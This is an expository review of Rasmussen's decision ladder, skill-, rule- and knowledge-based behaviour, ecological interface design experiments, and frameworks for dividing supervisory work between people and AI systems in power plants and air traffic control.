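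In the earlier example, a power station that heats a city loses part of its cooling on a freezing evening. An alarm alerts the operator, who climbs the left side of the ladder by observing the flows and temperatures and then identifying the state of the plant, in which one cooling circuit is carrying half its normal flow. At the top of the ladder, the operator works out what this could lead to and weighs the goals it affects, which are warm homes and a safe reactor. On the way down the right side, the operator chooses a target state, such as running at reduced power, plans the steps to reach it, and carries them out.

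Experts seldom go through every step of the decision ladder. An operator who has often seen a pump fail may go straight from the alarm to starting the spare. Another may identify the state of the plant and immediately know what to do, without weighing any goals. Rasmussen and Lind drew these shortcuts as lines across the ladder. Rasmussen and Goodstein described them as a large set of if-then rules, the same kind of expertise that engineers in the 1980s were collecting to build expert systems. They thought the complete sequence was probably used mostly by novices.

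Shortcuts save time but can mislead operators when a situation only looks familiar. The crew at Three Mile Island saw a high water level and reduced the water supply without correctly identifying the state of the plant. Rasmussen and Goodstein therefore wanted displays that would warn experienced operators of the danger of a hasty response and then help them reason through the problem. Good troubleshooters can sometimes do this for themselves. Rasmussen and Lind cite work by the engineer William Rouse, who found that experts start from familiar symptoms but recognise when these have become unreliable and switch to a careful search, comparing each part of the system with how it should normally behave.

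The ladder maps possible routes, and Rasmussen and Lind stressed that it does not model what any particular person does. The same step can also be carried out in different modes. For example, an operator can identify the state of a plant by recognising a symptom, looking it up in a table, or reasoning about how the plant works.

### A mode is not a level

The ladder can make the modes look like a ranking by importance. Its highest point is the weighing of goals, which resembles the top of the abstraction hierarchy, and only someone who reasons things through gets that far. Rasmussen and Goodstein also explained that diagnosis often moves up through the levels, from physical readings to their consequences for the plant, and that planning moves back down to the available equipment. Together, these points can suggest that knowledge-based behaviour concerns purposes while rule-based behaviour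 concerns valves and wires.

This would be a mistake, because the levels describe what a person is thinking about and the modes describe how the person goes about it. In 1983 Rasmussen presented the five levels, including physical form, as kinds of model that people can use when they reason in the knowledge-based mode. The combinations below use the power station and the laundry's water tank.

| | About functional purpose | About physical form |
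|---|---|---|
| **Rule-based** | The release of radioactive material is about to exceed the limit, so the operator shuts the reactor down. | A seal has cracked, so the fitter replaces it with one of the same size. |
| **Knowledge-based** | Shutting down would leave a hospital without heat, and no policy covers this, so the supervisor works out which purpose should give way. | A new pipe blocks the access panel, so the electrician works out another way to remove the heating element. |

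The rule about releases serves one of the most important purposes of a nuclear power station, keeping radioactive material away from people. The operator who follows it does not have to weigh safety against production, because somebody else decided years earlier that safety comes first once the release nears the limit. If the condition is easy to measure, a machine can apply the rule without an operator. Rasmussen and Goodstein noted that when there is very little time or the consequences are very serious, designers automate the shutdown or order operators to follow the emergency procedure strictly. Designers therefore often take the most important decision in an emergency away from the operator before most others.

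Operators still have to do some thinking. Rasmussen and Goodstein observed that designers are seldom completely confident in their automatic systems, so they ask operators to check that a safety system has acted properly and to step in if it has not. As with the interlock, operators can judge this only if they know the designer's reasons. They can thus serve the same purpose by following a rule at one moment and need fresh reasoning to serve it a minute later.

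The electrician at the blocked panel has the opposite problem. Clearly, the laundry needs warm water and the tank needs a new element to heat it. The difficulty is purely spatial. The electrician has to picture whether the element will come out at an angle or whether cutting the pipe would be easier. No procedure covers this, because nobody expected the pipe to be there.

Rule-based and knowledge-based behaviour can occur at any level of the abstraction hierarchy. Skill-based behaviour consists mainly of bodily movement, so it has much more to do with physical things than with purposes. The mode of behaviour and the level of abstraction are therefore not completely independent.

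The difference affects how work is divided between people and machines. Knowledge-based work means reasoning without a ready rule, at whatever level the problem lies. If a company reserves this work for people, the electrician's puzzle stays with a person and a computer can take over the shutdown. If it reserves decisions about purpose instead, the shutdown stays with a person and a sufficiently capable robot may deal with the pipe. The engineer Missy Cummings has used the modes to assign work, while other proposals refer to levels. The two kinds of proposal can sound alike because both seem to leave people with "the higher things".

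### Do the modes apply to an AI model?

Rasmussen and Goodstein allowed the decision maker on the ladder to be either a human or a computer, but Rasmussen offered the modes as categories of human performance. He required any model of that performance to reproduce people's limits and errors as well as their successes. A person who has adapted well to a task does what the task demands, so success reveals more about the task than about the person's mind. Two different mechanisms can reach the same right answer and show their differences only when they fail. Rasmussen therefore would not accept the if-then programs of the AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon as theories of human thought unless they also represented how people fail.

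By this standard, an AI model that correctly diagnoses an unfamiliar fault has not necessarily shown knowledge-based behaviour. But Rasmussen was asking whether a program explains human behaviour, while the owner of a power station wants to know whether the model can deal with the fault. For that purpose, it may not matter whether the model's errors resemble human ones.

Van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024), in *Framing Automation and Human Error*, used the modes to describe machines. They classed an autopilot's continuous corrections as skill-based and Boeing's MCAS software as rule-based. MCAS was supposed to push the nose of a 737 MAX down when the aircraft was close to a stall. It acted on three signs: a high reading for the wing's angle to the airflow, an autopilot that was off, and fully retracted flaps. It then moved the nose down for 8.5 seconds and repeated this while the signs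 remained. The angle reading was false in two fatal crashes.

Van Paassen and colleagues imagined a person watching the same data. The angle reading had been high since the start of the flight, yet the aircraft was accelerating and climbing normally, so someone who knew how aircraft fly would have concluded that the sensor had failed. Boeing's repair added two more conditions to the software's rule, one of them that the aircraft's two angle sensors must agree. The software now catches this particular fault, but still by following a rule.

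They judged that AI was not really aware of context or goals, and that current applications needed only the first two modes. That may have been reasonable for the self-driving systems they had in mind, but it is no longer true of AI in general. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, describe language-model agents that write out their reasoning and plan their actions before taking them. The judgement was arguably too broad even for older machines, since a 1980s computer using Lind's flow models could already reason from a model of the plant, although people had to supply both the model and the goals.

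It is harder to tell which mode an AI model is using in a given case. Rasmussen identified people's modes partly from what they said while working. He doubted that such reports reveal mental processes, but thought them good enough to identify the mode. An agent's written reasoning looks like similar evidence. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep it for investigators, but warn that it does not always match the reasoning that produced the action. Even careful written reasoning may closely copy a solution in the training data rather than work out a new one, and in Rasmussen's terms copying would be nearer to following a rule.

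Researchers who study AI errors have tended to borrow the general idea but change the categories. *A Hierarchical Error Framework for Reliable Automated Coding in Communication Research* (2025) starts from Reason's three types of error but replaces them with layers called knowledge, reasoning and complexity, because it does not assume that AI systems mirror human cognition. Ezell and colleagues sort agents' errors into observation, understanding, decision-making and action, which is close to the order of the decision ladder. They do not assume human-like thought either, so a coding agent that overlooks part of a program has made an error of observation, whatever happened inside the model.

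*TEAM-SimHRA* comes closest to Rasmussen's demand for human errors, although it does not use his modes. In it, Xiao, Tong and colleagues (2026) had language models play three members of the Three Mile Island crew, not including Frederick and Faust. The simulation ran for 15 rounds of about ten minutes each, and the models received news of the plant according to the historical timeline. The simulated crew took 134.8 minutes to reach the right decision, close to the real crew's 138, but the instructions for each role included typical behaviour under stress, such as deferring to authority or sticking to a diagnosis. Another model monitored the simulation for "historically implausible recovery" and secretly steered the players back. Even with these measures, only 43.5% of the checks on whether the simulation resembled the accident were positive. If the models had to be prevented from recovering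 too soon, the long delay is weak evidence that they share the limits that delayed the real crew.

Marx, Maia Avelino and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Have the Knowledge We Need?*, apply the modes to the work instead of the AI model. They call Rasmussen's scheme "human-centric" and use it to describe how routine a problem is and what knowledge it requires. They then consider how serious the consequences are, how clear the goal is and how many solutions are possible, before dividing the work between people and AI. In their car factory example, an AI system inspects the paint on familiar parts by itself, but a person checks its decisions when a new part arrives. People and AI choose the site of a new factory together, because the situation is new and a bad choice is hard to undo. These examples illustrate the method, but Marx and colleagues did not test whether it leads to better decisions.

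The method must also account for tasks that are routine for one decision maker and new to another. An experienced inspector may recognise a scratch on a part that the AI system has never seen. Conversely, a company's managers may choose a factory site once in their careers, while a language model may have learned from accounts of hundreds of such choices.

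## Experiments that showed operators the higher levels

The operators at Three Mile Island had to infer the state of the reactor from instruments that seldom showed it directly. In the late 1980s, Rasmussen and Kim Vicente proposed displays that would reduce the need for such inference by showing the plant's balances and functions alongside its equipment. Researchers tested such displays on students and later on licensed nuclear operators.

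Rasmussen and Vicente called their method ecological interface design, after the psychologist James Gibson's ecological theory of perception. Conventional control rooms gave each sensor its own indicator and left operators to combine the readings. Vicente and Rasmussen (1990), in *The Ecology of Human-Machine Systems II*, compared this to tying your shoes with robot arms by typing commands and watching fifteen meters that show the positions of the laces, the arms and the shoe. In ecological interface design, the designer first describes the plant with the abstraction hierarchy to determine what the display must contain. The designer then draws the relations between variables as shapes, so that operators can see a balance instead of calculating it. Operators should also be able to act on the picture, for example by dragging a valve's pointer to a new setting. The same display should support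 habit, rule-following and reasoning, but Rasmussen and Vicente (1988) wrote in *On Applying the Skills, Rules, Knowledge Framework to Interface Design* that it should not force operators into a higher mode than the task demands.

### Two reservoirs and two displays

The early experiments used DURESS, the Dual Reservoir System Simulation, a computer model of a small heating plant. Two streams of water, each with a pump and three valves, can feed either of two reservoirs, and each reservoir has its own heater. The operator has to keep one reservoir at 40 °C and the other at 20 °C, with enough water in both to meet an outside demand. Changes take effect after a delay. Heating an empty reservoir damages it, and adjusting a valve for one reservoir can alter the flow to the other.

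The physical display is a diagram of this equipment that shows sixteen values: the settings of the valves, pumps and heaters, and the volume, temperature and outflow of each reservoir. The second display, which Vicente called physical plus functional, shows these and eighteen more, including the flow through every valve and pump, the heat from each heater, and the water and energy entering each reservoir.

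The second display draws each reservoir's water balance as a kind of funnel. A bar at the top represents the inflow and a bar at the bottom the outflow, and the slope of the line between their ends represents how fast the volume should be changing:

dV/dt = (W₁ − W₂) / ρ,

where V is the volume, W₁ and W₂ are the masses of water flowing in and out each second, and ρ is the density of water. If the bottom is wider than the top, the reservoir should be emptying. A second funnel does the same for energy. Between the two, a slanted line converts the stored energy E into the temperature T, following

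T = E / (ρcV),

where c is the heat needed to warm a kilogram of water by one degree.

Suppose 6 kilograms of water flow into a reservoir every second and 5 flow out to meet the demand, but the volume stays the same. One kilogram per second must be leaking. On the second display, the funnel leans to show that the level should be rising, but the volume bar does not move. An operator with the physical display would have to work out the inflow from the valve settings before noticing anything odd.

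The second equation also implies that it is better to settle the volume before the temperature, because a change in volume alters the temperature but a change in heating does not alter the volume. Vicente and Rasmussen reported that most people in an earlier study of a similar system discovered this after twelve trials, and they expected operators to learn it faster when they could see the slanted line move with the volume.

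Both displays include functional purpose, since each shows the required temperatures and the demand for water. The second adds the two levels below, abstract function and generalized function. Comparing the displays can therefore reveal whether information about balances and functions helps people who already know what the plant is for, but not how well people judge purposes. DURESS also represents abstract function only in its older sense, as flows of mass and energy, so nothing on the screen would help an operator decide which reservoir matters more if there were too little water for both.

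### Students in search of a fault

Vicente (1992), in *Memory recall in a process control system*, tested the two displays on 24 graduate students. Twelve were studying mechanical or nuclear engineering, and the other twelve had never majored in science or engineering. Each student spent two sessions with each display, and the whole experiment took four to six hours per student.

The students watched the plant run for 25 to 30 seconds at a time without operating it, estimated all 34 values from memory, and then said whether anything was wrong and, if so, what. Each session had ten such clips. Two showed normal operation and three showed a fault, which could be a leak, a blocked valve or a change in the temperature of the incoming water. For the other five, Vicente had mixed readings from different clips, so the plant appeared to break the laws of physics.

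With the second display, the students were better at telling physically possible behaviour from nonsense, telling faults from normal operation, and naming the exact condition. If the displays had been equally good, differences this large would have arisen by chance in fewer than one in a thousand experiments. The students also remembered the values that mattered most to the diagnosis better.

The engineers had averaged 14.7 out of 20 on a test of the relevant physics, and the others 9.6. Yet the main analysis found no significant difference between the groups in diagnosis or in how much the second display helped them. With only twelve people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. *Supporting operator problem solving through ecological interface design* (Vicente, Christoffersen and Pereklita, 1995) did report some evidence that people need theoretical training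 to get the full benefit.

It is harder to tell which part of the second display helped. Vicente and Rasmussen had argued that analysis should settle what a display contains and experiments should only find the best form, but this comparison changed both content and form. A blocked valve is easy to spot on the second display because it shows that the valve is open and the flow through it is zero. The physical display does not show that flow. Some of the advantage may therefore have come from the extra readings for single pipes rather than the balances.

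Vicente, Christoffersen and Pereklita also studied the order in which people searched. Those who diagnosed faults well with the second display tended to start at a high level of abstraction and work down to the details, as Rasmussen had recommended. This fits his theory, although people who already understood the plant may have been better at both searching and diagnosing. Previous experience with DURESS predicted performance better than any other background factor.

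A few hours of practice may not show how operators perform after years with the same display. Christoffersen, Hunter and Vicente (1994) therefore ran a six-month study, first reported in *Ecological interface design and operator competencies: a (very) long-term study*. One group ran DURESS II, an interactive version of the plant, with an ecological display, and another used a conventional diagram of pipes and instruments. Both groups started the plant, adjusted it, shut it down, and dealt with routine and unusual faults. At the end, the groups swapped displays.

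*Ecological Interface Design and Fault Management Performance* reports that, overall, people using the ecological display detected and compensated for faults faster and diagnosed them more accurately, but individuals differed substantially. Because people with the conventional diagram had months to learn how the plant's variables were related, the overall advantage makes it less likely that such a display merely saves beginners some time. Borst, Visser and colleagues, who later studied whether ecological displays help build expertise, called the six-month findings encouraging but noted that the participants were students and that the studies had several limitations.

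The experimenters chose the faults in these experiments, so only the participants had not foreseen them. Vicente and Rasmussen had reason to expect that displays of the higher levels would also help with faults that nobody foresaw, because mass and energy are conserved even in a broken plant. But they conceded that operators have to trust the designer, who decides in advance which properties to display. In their shoe-tying example, a reading of the tension in the laces would help to reveal a broken lace, but the designer had not thought to include that reading.

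The experiments compared people using one display with people using another, but not with a computer that had the same information. To score how consistent the students' memories were, Vicente used nine equations that hold whenever DURESS is working normally. In one, the flow into a reservoir equals the sum of the flows from the two streams. Another gives the share of a stream that should pass through each of two open valves. A simple program could check these equations against live readings and would catch a blocked valve as soon as the flow stopped. Lind's flow models used measured and intended flows in much the same way. The DURESS results are good evidence that balances help people find faults, but no evidence that only people can use balances or that people would use them better than the program.

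### Six crews in a nuclear simulator

Results from students working with two reservoirs may not apply to a power station. Lau, Jamieson and colleagues (2008), in *Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design*, tested ecological displays on licensed operators at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway. The simulator was a detailed model of a 1,200-megawatt boiling water reactor, and the six crews came from a plant identical to the simulated one. Each crew had a reactor operator and a turbine operator. The new displays covered only the turbine side, so the results concern six turbine operators.

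The operators worked with three kinds of display. The traditional displays reproduced the plant's original wall panels on a screen. The advanced displays kept the same diagrams and added graphics and small trend charts that process experts had chosen. The ecological displays followed Vicente and Rasmussen's method. Because the advanced displays also had modern graphics, this was a harder test of the ecological displays than a comparison with the old panels alone.

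The crews trained for six hours on the first day. Over the next two days they worked through six scenarios, three that the plant's procedures could resolve and three that they could not. An attentive operator might notice a problem in the first five to ten minutes of each scenario, before any alarm sounded. The crew then had 30 to 40 minutes to deal with it. Experts had written down the best response to each scenario beforehand, and one of them watched the crew and gave up to three points for each expected action. Lau and colleagues adjusted the scores statistically for how heavy the operators found the workload.

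The ecological displays gave a clear advantage only in scenarios without a procedure, and only before the first alarm. Differences elsewhere were negligible, and the kind of display had no significant effect overall. The pattern as a whole was statistically significant (p = 0.02) and accounted for about 12% of the variation in the scores.

This partly fits the theory, since an operator with a good procedure has less need to see the balances. Early detection also matters a great deal, because an operator who notices a problem before the alarm may keep it from growing. But the theory also predicted an advantage after the alarm in scenarios without a procedure, and none appeared. Lau and colleagues suggested that operators were by then mostly carrying out plans they had already made, and that all three displays had the same controls for this. Both explanations are plausible, but they came after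 the result and a new experiment would be needed to test them.

The trial also produced few observations. Each operator worked with each combination of display and scenario type only once, so the advantage of the ecological displays rests on six short periods of monitoring, one for each turbine operator. The trial also tested a mixture of old and new displays, because the operators still had to use traditional ones for the rest of the plant. Lau and colleagues noted that such mixtures are common in industry.

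In *Supporting situation awareness through ecological interface design*, Burns, Jamieson and colleagues (2007) reported that the ecological displays helped the operators understand what was happening in scenarios the plant was not designed for, where they could not rely on procedures. The displays did not improve understanding in scenarios with procedures. The agreement is reassuring but not independent confirmation, because the measurements came from the same experiment. Some support comes from an earlier test by Jamieson of an ecological display on licensed operators in a petrochemical simulator. According to Lau and colleagues, its results agreed with many of the laboratory findings.

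The experimenters told the crews to maintain the original power level and operate safely, and the experts had already settled what counted as a good response. As in the DURESS experiments, the crews benefited from seeing more clearly how the plant was departing from a purpose that someone else had set.

### Concerns about the method

By the time of the nuclear trial, designers had applied the method well beyond process plants. Van Paassen, Borst and colleagues (2018), in *Ecological Interface Design for Vehicle Locomotion Control*, describe uses in medical devices, aircraft and air traffic control. Pilots seldom need to find the root cause of a mechanical failure during a flight. They reconfigure the aircraft, manage the remaining resources and find somewhere to land, so their displays mainly support planning and steering.

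Not all the results have been good. Borst, Flach and Ellerbroek reviewed the method's first 25 years in *Beyond Ecological Interface Design* (2014) and wrote that many studies, including their own, had led to usability concerns and to misconceptions about whether it was workable. McIlroy and Stanton (2015) reviewed its applications and found that designers used it in different ways, so displays labelled "ecological" may not all test the same idea.

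*How Do Visualization Choices Affect Human Decision-Making?* compares two air traffic displays, HIPS and SSD, that deal with the same problem but draw the limits on safe manoeuvres differently. In light traffic, people using HIPS responded faster and gave fewer commands, but they also left smaller safety margins. People rated SSD higher, but their actions with it varied more. So even when a display includes the right levels, the way it draws them can affect how cautiously people act, and users' opinions may be a poor guide to that effect.

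### Managers and operational staff

Members of a control room team may work at different levels of abstraction depending on their role. For *Levels of abstraction in human supervisory control teams*, Stanton, Ashleigh and colleagues (2006) interviewed staff at two energy distribution companies with partly automated systems. They found that managers worked mainly at the levels of functional purpose and abstract function, and operational staff mainly at physical function and physical form. Stanton, Salmon and colleagues interviewed staff at one energy company for *The role of the abstraction hierarchy in team performance* and also found that the level depended on the role.

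The interviews are the most direct evidence that people in different posts use different levels. They describe how the companies had already divided work and authority, and do not show that an experienced technician would weigh the same purposes any worse than a manager. Their apparent support for leaving the top levels to a particular group is therefore limited.

Neither group worked mainly at generalized function, the level that connects priorities to equipment. Someone or something has to translate "keep the hospital supplied" into a function such as rerouting power before a technician can choose a switch. Stanton, Ashleigh and colleagues argued that managers and operational staff belong to a wider problem-solving system that also includes technology. Automation may therefore already do part of this translation.

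### When the display is about a machine's decisions

In the DURESS and nuclear experiments, operators used the display to understand a physical process. A supervisor of an automatic decision maker also has to understand what the machine is doing and whether its decisions are sound. Van Paassen and colleagues describe how displays may change as automation takes over more work. An operator who directs a drone's mission no longer needs to see everything the autopilot controls, so the designer can leave out some lower functions and focus on matters such as fuel for the whole trip.

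However, automation sometimes takes over the middle levels of a job and leaves the highest and lowest to a person. Van Paassen and colleagues point out that a car's navigation device works out the route but leaves the driver to enter the destination and turn the wheel.

A supervisor who sees only the higher functions may also miss the reason for a bad decision. In a 2017 experiment, Borst and colleagues gave people automated advice on keeping aircraft apart, some of it based on faulty sensor data. According to the summary *Ecological Interface Design for Fault Diagnosis of Automated Advice in ATC*, some displays had explicit means-ends links between the radar picture and a diagram of the safe manoeuvres, so people could trace the higher-level diagram back to the readings beneath it. In complex traffic, these links made people significantly better at detecting and diagnosing the faults.

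Researchers have begun to design displays for supervising AI air traffic controllers, but *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) notes that no system in operation automates human controllers' decisions. Existing tools predict flight paths and identify possible conflicts without suggesting what to do. Studies of how controllers supervise an AI system therefore have to rely mainly on simulations and prototypes.

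*Empowering Human-AI Collaboration in Air Traffic Control through Smart Interaction Design* presents a prototype interface that lets a human controller supervise DIRC, an AI-based controller that detects and resolves conflicts between aircraft and coordinates their handover from one controller to the next. The designers wanted the human to keep track of the traffic without being overwhelmed by the extra work of monitoring DIRC. This is a supervisor's job in Sheridan and Hennessy's sense, except that the machine now makes decisions that controllers have always made.

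*Towards a unified taxonomy* (2025) reports a survey of air traffic controllers and drone experts about displays for automated drone traffic management. The respondents considered transparent algorithms essential, especially when the automation fails. In normal operation, they generally preferred "operational" transparency, roughly the information a person needs to do the job, to "engineering" transparency about how the algorithm works. The survey measured opinions of prototypes, whereas the DURESS and nuclear experiments measured how well people found faults. These opinions call for caution because, in the comparison of HIPS and SSD, people preferred the display that made their actions less consistent.

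## Proposals for which levels people should keep

An interface that shows an operator every level of a plant does not determine which decisions the operator should make. Researchers have proposed several ways to decide this since the early 1980s. Some do not divide the work by level of abstraction, and some give people no permanent level.

### Matching strategies to people and computers

Rasmussen and Lind treated dividing work between operator and computer as the last step in designing a control system. The designer first describes the flows of mass and energy the plant needs and works out which measurements and control actions will maintain them. The designer then lists the strategies that could accomplish each step of a decision, and finally compares what each strategy requires with what designers, operators and computers can supply.

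Diagnosis shows why Rasmussen and Lind compared strategies rather than whole tasks. An expert troubleshooter starts with familiar symptoms and switches to a systematic search if those prove unreliable. A computer can support that search, which takes a lot of memory and careful inference. Rasmussen and Lind recommended the reverse order for a computer that makes the diagnosis itself. It would search systematically until it could narrow the fault down no further, then ask the operator for knowledge it lacked, such as the location of a recent repair.

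In clear-cut cases, they expected this method to produce ordinary designs, with automatic controllers for steady running and fixed sequences for starting and stopping. The same comparison led them to doubt a "once-and-for-all" division in complex emergencies, because the best match could change several times before a decision was complete. For example, nobody knows in advance what will cause a power station to lose cooling. The operator may think within seconds of a valve that a fitter replaced that morning, but the computer is more likely to find several small leaks that have combined.

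Rasmussen and Lind reserved no level of the abstraction hierarchy for people. Under their method, what people keep depends on how human abilities compare with a computer's, so a better computer would change the result.

Rasmussen and Goodstein gave operators a more definite role, as the designer's representatives on site. They contrasted this with two other arrangements. In one, the designer takes over a subgoal by installing automatic protection, and the operators keep production going within the limits it sets. In the other, the operators diagnose the accident and then look up the priorities and plan that the designer prepared for accidents of that type. In that case the designer has already decided the purpose, and the operators work at the levels below it.

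Rasmussen and Goodstein expected this last arrangement to be unreliable if operators had to follow the plans strictly. Real accidents vary more than a designer's categories, and the equipment a plan relies on may be under repair. They left the choice of priorities to the operators, who knew about current maintenance and had experience of how the plant really ran. They also considered the operators capable of taking on the authority and responsibility.

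The objection to stored plans is strong, but it does not apply to a machine that reasons about an accident as it unfolds. Such a machine isn't confined to the designer's categories, and with access to the maintenance records it could also identify which pumps are out of service. The argument then rests on the operators' responsibility and any local knowledge that nobody has recorded.

### Expertise under uncertainty

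Rasmussen's modes of behaviour offer another way to divide the work. Cummings (2014), in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, arranged skill-based, rule-based and knowledge-based behaviour in order of increasing uncertainty and placed a fourth kind, expertise, at the top. On this view, people become experts by applying their knowledge in very different conditions. A pilot who has dealt with many system failures has more expertise than one who has flown the same number of hours without any.

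Cummings considered skill-based tasks the best candidates for automation. People struggle to concentrate on a steady task for more than 20 to 30 minutes, and their muscles respond about half a second late. Rule-based tasks were possible candidates if the rules were well established and tested. A computer could organise and filter the data for knowledge-based tasks. She judged human reasoning superior in situations that called for expertise, but thought automation could assist as a teammate.

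The mode alone did not determine whether a machine could take over a task, because the machine also has to sense what is happening. Cummings noted that robotic surgery was still a form of remote control, since the instruments lacked sensors reliable enough to let them correct their own movements. A route planner has a similar weakness at the level of rules. It can calculate the quickest route but may not detect that an accident has blocked the road.

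Cummings gave the example of the airliner that landed on the Hudson River in 2009 after losing engine power. She classed the captain's choice between the river and a nearby airport as knowledge-based behaviour. Meanwhile, the aircraft's computers trimmed it and worked out the best gliding speed, a task that pilots find difficult. She wanted designers to aim for this kind of collaboration. In an experiment she cited, a highly automated team of search robots did up to 50% better with a person coaching it than alone.

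Cummings wrote that knowledge-based reasoning, and especially true expertise, were "for now" beyond computers. She argued that programs broke down when they encountered something their designers had not included, and that nobody could reproduce intuition. Her evidence, now dated, included a program that had learned from unlabelled images and recognised what they showed with only 15.8% accuracy. She also regarded IBM's question-answering system Watson as a fast database search rather than a reasoner.

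Cummings's assumption about what machines can't do no longer holds, because general-purpose AI models now work through problems for which nobody has supplied a rule. Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin (2026), in *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale*, argue that generative AI, which nearly a billion people use, also falls outside the conditions under which researchers developed their theories of automation. They say nobody yet knows whether the known effects of automation on human performance will persist, grow or change. Older findings about the people who supervise machines are therefore a less certain guide.

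Her concern with uncertainty has aged better, since a machine that reasons well can still go wrong if its sensors mislead it. But people can go wrong in the same way. Cummings described the 2009 loss of Air France flight 447, in which ice caused false instrument readings and the pilots lacked the knowledge or expertise to cope. Giving uncertain situations to people does not guarantee that an expert will be present.

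### How abstract the commands are

In *Applying control abstraction to the design of human–agent teams* (2020), Johnson, Miller and colleagues proposed a scale called the Level of Human Control Abstraction. They graded systems by the commands an operator has to give, objecting that levels of automation centre on the technology. Their five levels are direct, augmented, parametric, goal-oriented and mission-capable. A drone operator's commands could range from moving a control stick, to entering a height and speed, to ordering a survey of a valley.

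Johnson and colleagues found examples of all five levels among existing systems, many of which let the operator work at more than one. They suggested that less detailed commands take less attention, and that designers should let operators choose how detailed to be. People are thus moved to higher levels to spare their attention, but they may still steer by hand if they want to.

A person can give an abstract command without deciding its purpose. Someone may order a drone to survey a valley to find a missing walker, to count deer, or because a manager said so. The command is equally abstract in all three cases, but only the first two reasons include what the survey is for. The drone may not have been told the reason in any of them. If it spots an injured stranger halfway through a deer count, the command to survey the valley does not settle whether it should stop.

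### A level above purpose

*A framework for describing interaction between human operators and autonomous, automated, and manual control systems* (Lundberg and Johansson, 2020) added a sixth level, called frames, above functional purpose. A frame is a person's view of what kind of situation or system they are dealing with, and it determines which purposes apply. In the paper's example, an emergency service sees a fire as something to put out, but people can also see it as a natural process to leave alone, a danger to run from, a way to get rid of rubbish or a source of energy. Putting the fire out makes sense as a purpose only within the first of these frames.

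The sixth level came from Lundberg and Johansson's comparison of Rasmussen's abstraction hierarchy with two other frameworks. The extended control model of Erik Hollnagel and David Woods describes a controller's activity, from correcting small deviations to setting overall targets. Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is going on. Lundberg and Johansson found the levels of all three similar. But neither the abstraction hierarchy nor the extended control model had a counterpart to the question of what kind of situation this is, which is central to research on how people make sense of events, so they gave that question its own row.

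The resulting scheme is called Levels of Autonomy in Cognitive Control. The table gives Rasmussen's nearest term for each level and the ways Lundberg and Johansson thought a person might intervene in an autonomous system.

| Level | Nearest term in Rasmussen | What it covers | How a person might intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| **6. Frames** | None | What kind of situation or system this is | Inform the system that this is an emergency transport |
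| **5. Effects** | Functional purpose | Why the system exists and its overall goals | Set or change a goal |
| **4. Values** | Abstract function | Calculated qualities, such as risk, and trade-offs between criteria | Change the priorities |
| **3. Generic** | Generalized function | Plans and functions that can serve in many situations | Choose another type of plan |
| **2. Implementations** | Physical function | How particular equipment carries out a plan in particular circumstances | Change how the system carries out the plan |
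| **1. Physical** | Physical form | Objects, their positions and physical actions | Change the resources available |

The fourth level combines both senses of abstract function, since it includes measures a computer can calculate and priorities somebody has to choose.

Lundberg and Johansson also devised a notation for following control over time. It has six lines, one for each level, on which an analyst marks every perception, decision and action. They used it to describe how an air traffic controller clears an aircraft to land. The controller finds the aircraft on the radar, a perception at the physical level, and decides that it is ready to land, which they place at the level of frames. The controller then checks the wind, scans the runway and decides, again at the level of frames, that the aircraft is clear to land.

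Their other example was a design for managing dense drone traffic over a city. The operator watches a map coloured by congestion or noise and sets a limit, and the automation then lets fewer drones take off. The operator sees, decides and acts at the level of values. Without the map, the operator would have to judge congestion from the movements of individual drones. The operator can also overrule the automation drone by drone, acting at the physical level on the same concern about congestion.

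Lundberg and Johansson offered designers terms for describing what a person or a machine controls. They did not say what people should control, or claim that people should keep the level of frames. In one of their examples, an aircraft's ground warning system instructs the pilot to pull up. The pilot has no real alternative but to comply, so Lundberg and Johansson treat the machine as the controller and the pilot as part of what it controls. They had not yet tried their framework in a complete design project.

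### What air traffic controllers would delegate

*Digital Assistant Concept for Enroute Air Traffic Management* (Lundberg, Klang and colleagues, 2025) combined the six levels with levels of automation, so that designers could describe both the kind of work and how much of it a machine does. The levels of automation come from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency and range from presenting information to a person, through delegation and collaboration, to autonomous systems with or without a human monitor. An assistant that plans a route and one that sets priorities between routes may both work by delegation, but the six levels distinguish them.

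They tried the approach on a proposed digital assistant for Swedish air traffic controllers. Two controllers, with 25 and 35 years of experience, took part in the workshop on site, along with a third person who had trained as a controller but had no operational experience. Two others contributed to parts of the workshop. The participants tested two versions of the assistant in a simulator and helped to design a third.

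In the first version, the assistant contacted the controller from a neighbouring sector to coordinate a flight close to the border. Participants considered this workable but wanted less detail about traffic that was not theirs. In the second, the assistant offered to take charge of one flight and resolve its conflicts with three others. Participants found this problematic because they did not know how the assistant would react if one of the other aircraft asked for a new route, which could happen at any moment. They also worried about losing their skills if the assistant handled most conflicts and handed back only the difficult ones.

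In the third version, a flight from Norway to Poland had to fly a longer route until a direct one was clear of restricted airspace. This can take 30 minutes. The controller would ask the assistant to keep checking and report when the direct route became available, and would then spend about ten seconds making sure no other aircraft was in the way. The participants trusted the assistant to check for restricted airspace but not for conflicts with other aircraft.

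Both checks belong to the level of implementations, so the level of the task can't explain the difference in trust. Lundberg and colleagues thought that the participants might have transferred their trust, or lack of it, from the existing tools that the assistant would use. They also pointed out that looking for a direct route serves efficiency while looking for conflicts serves safety, and controllers may be more cautious about safety. The study had too few participants to separate these explanations. Either way, the result counts against the idea that people will hand over low-level work and keep high-level work.

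In 2026, Lundberg, Duchevet and Spyrou used the combined scheme to assess six digital assistants for aviation in an online workshop, taking one key scenario from each. Most of the assistants covered several levels of automation. Adding the six levels helped show where the person and the AI each did their main cognitive work. This supports using the scheme to describe assistants, but it does not show whether assistants designed with it work better.

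### The user's role

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) grades AI agents by what the user does, not by what the decisions are about. The user's possible roles, in order of increasing autonomy for the agent, are operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Feng and colleagues argued that developers can choose this role separately from the agent's capability. For example, developers can require even a very capable agent to consult its user before every action.

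They illustrated the roles with one request for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. As an operator, the user plans the research and calls on the agent for summaries or searches. A collaborator divides the work with the agent and can take over its part. A consultant comments on the agent's plan and research questions. An approver supplies passwords and confirms the format of the report. An observer can only watch and, if necessary, switch the agent off.

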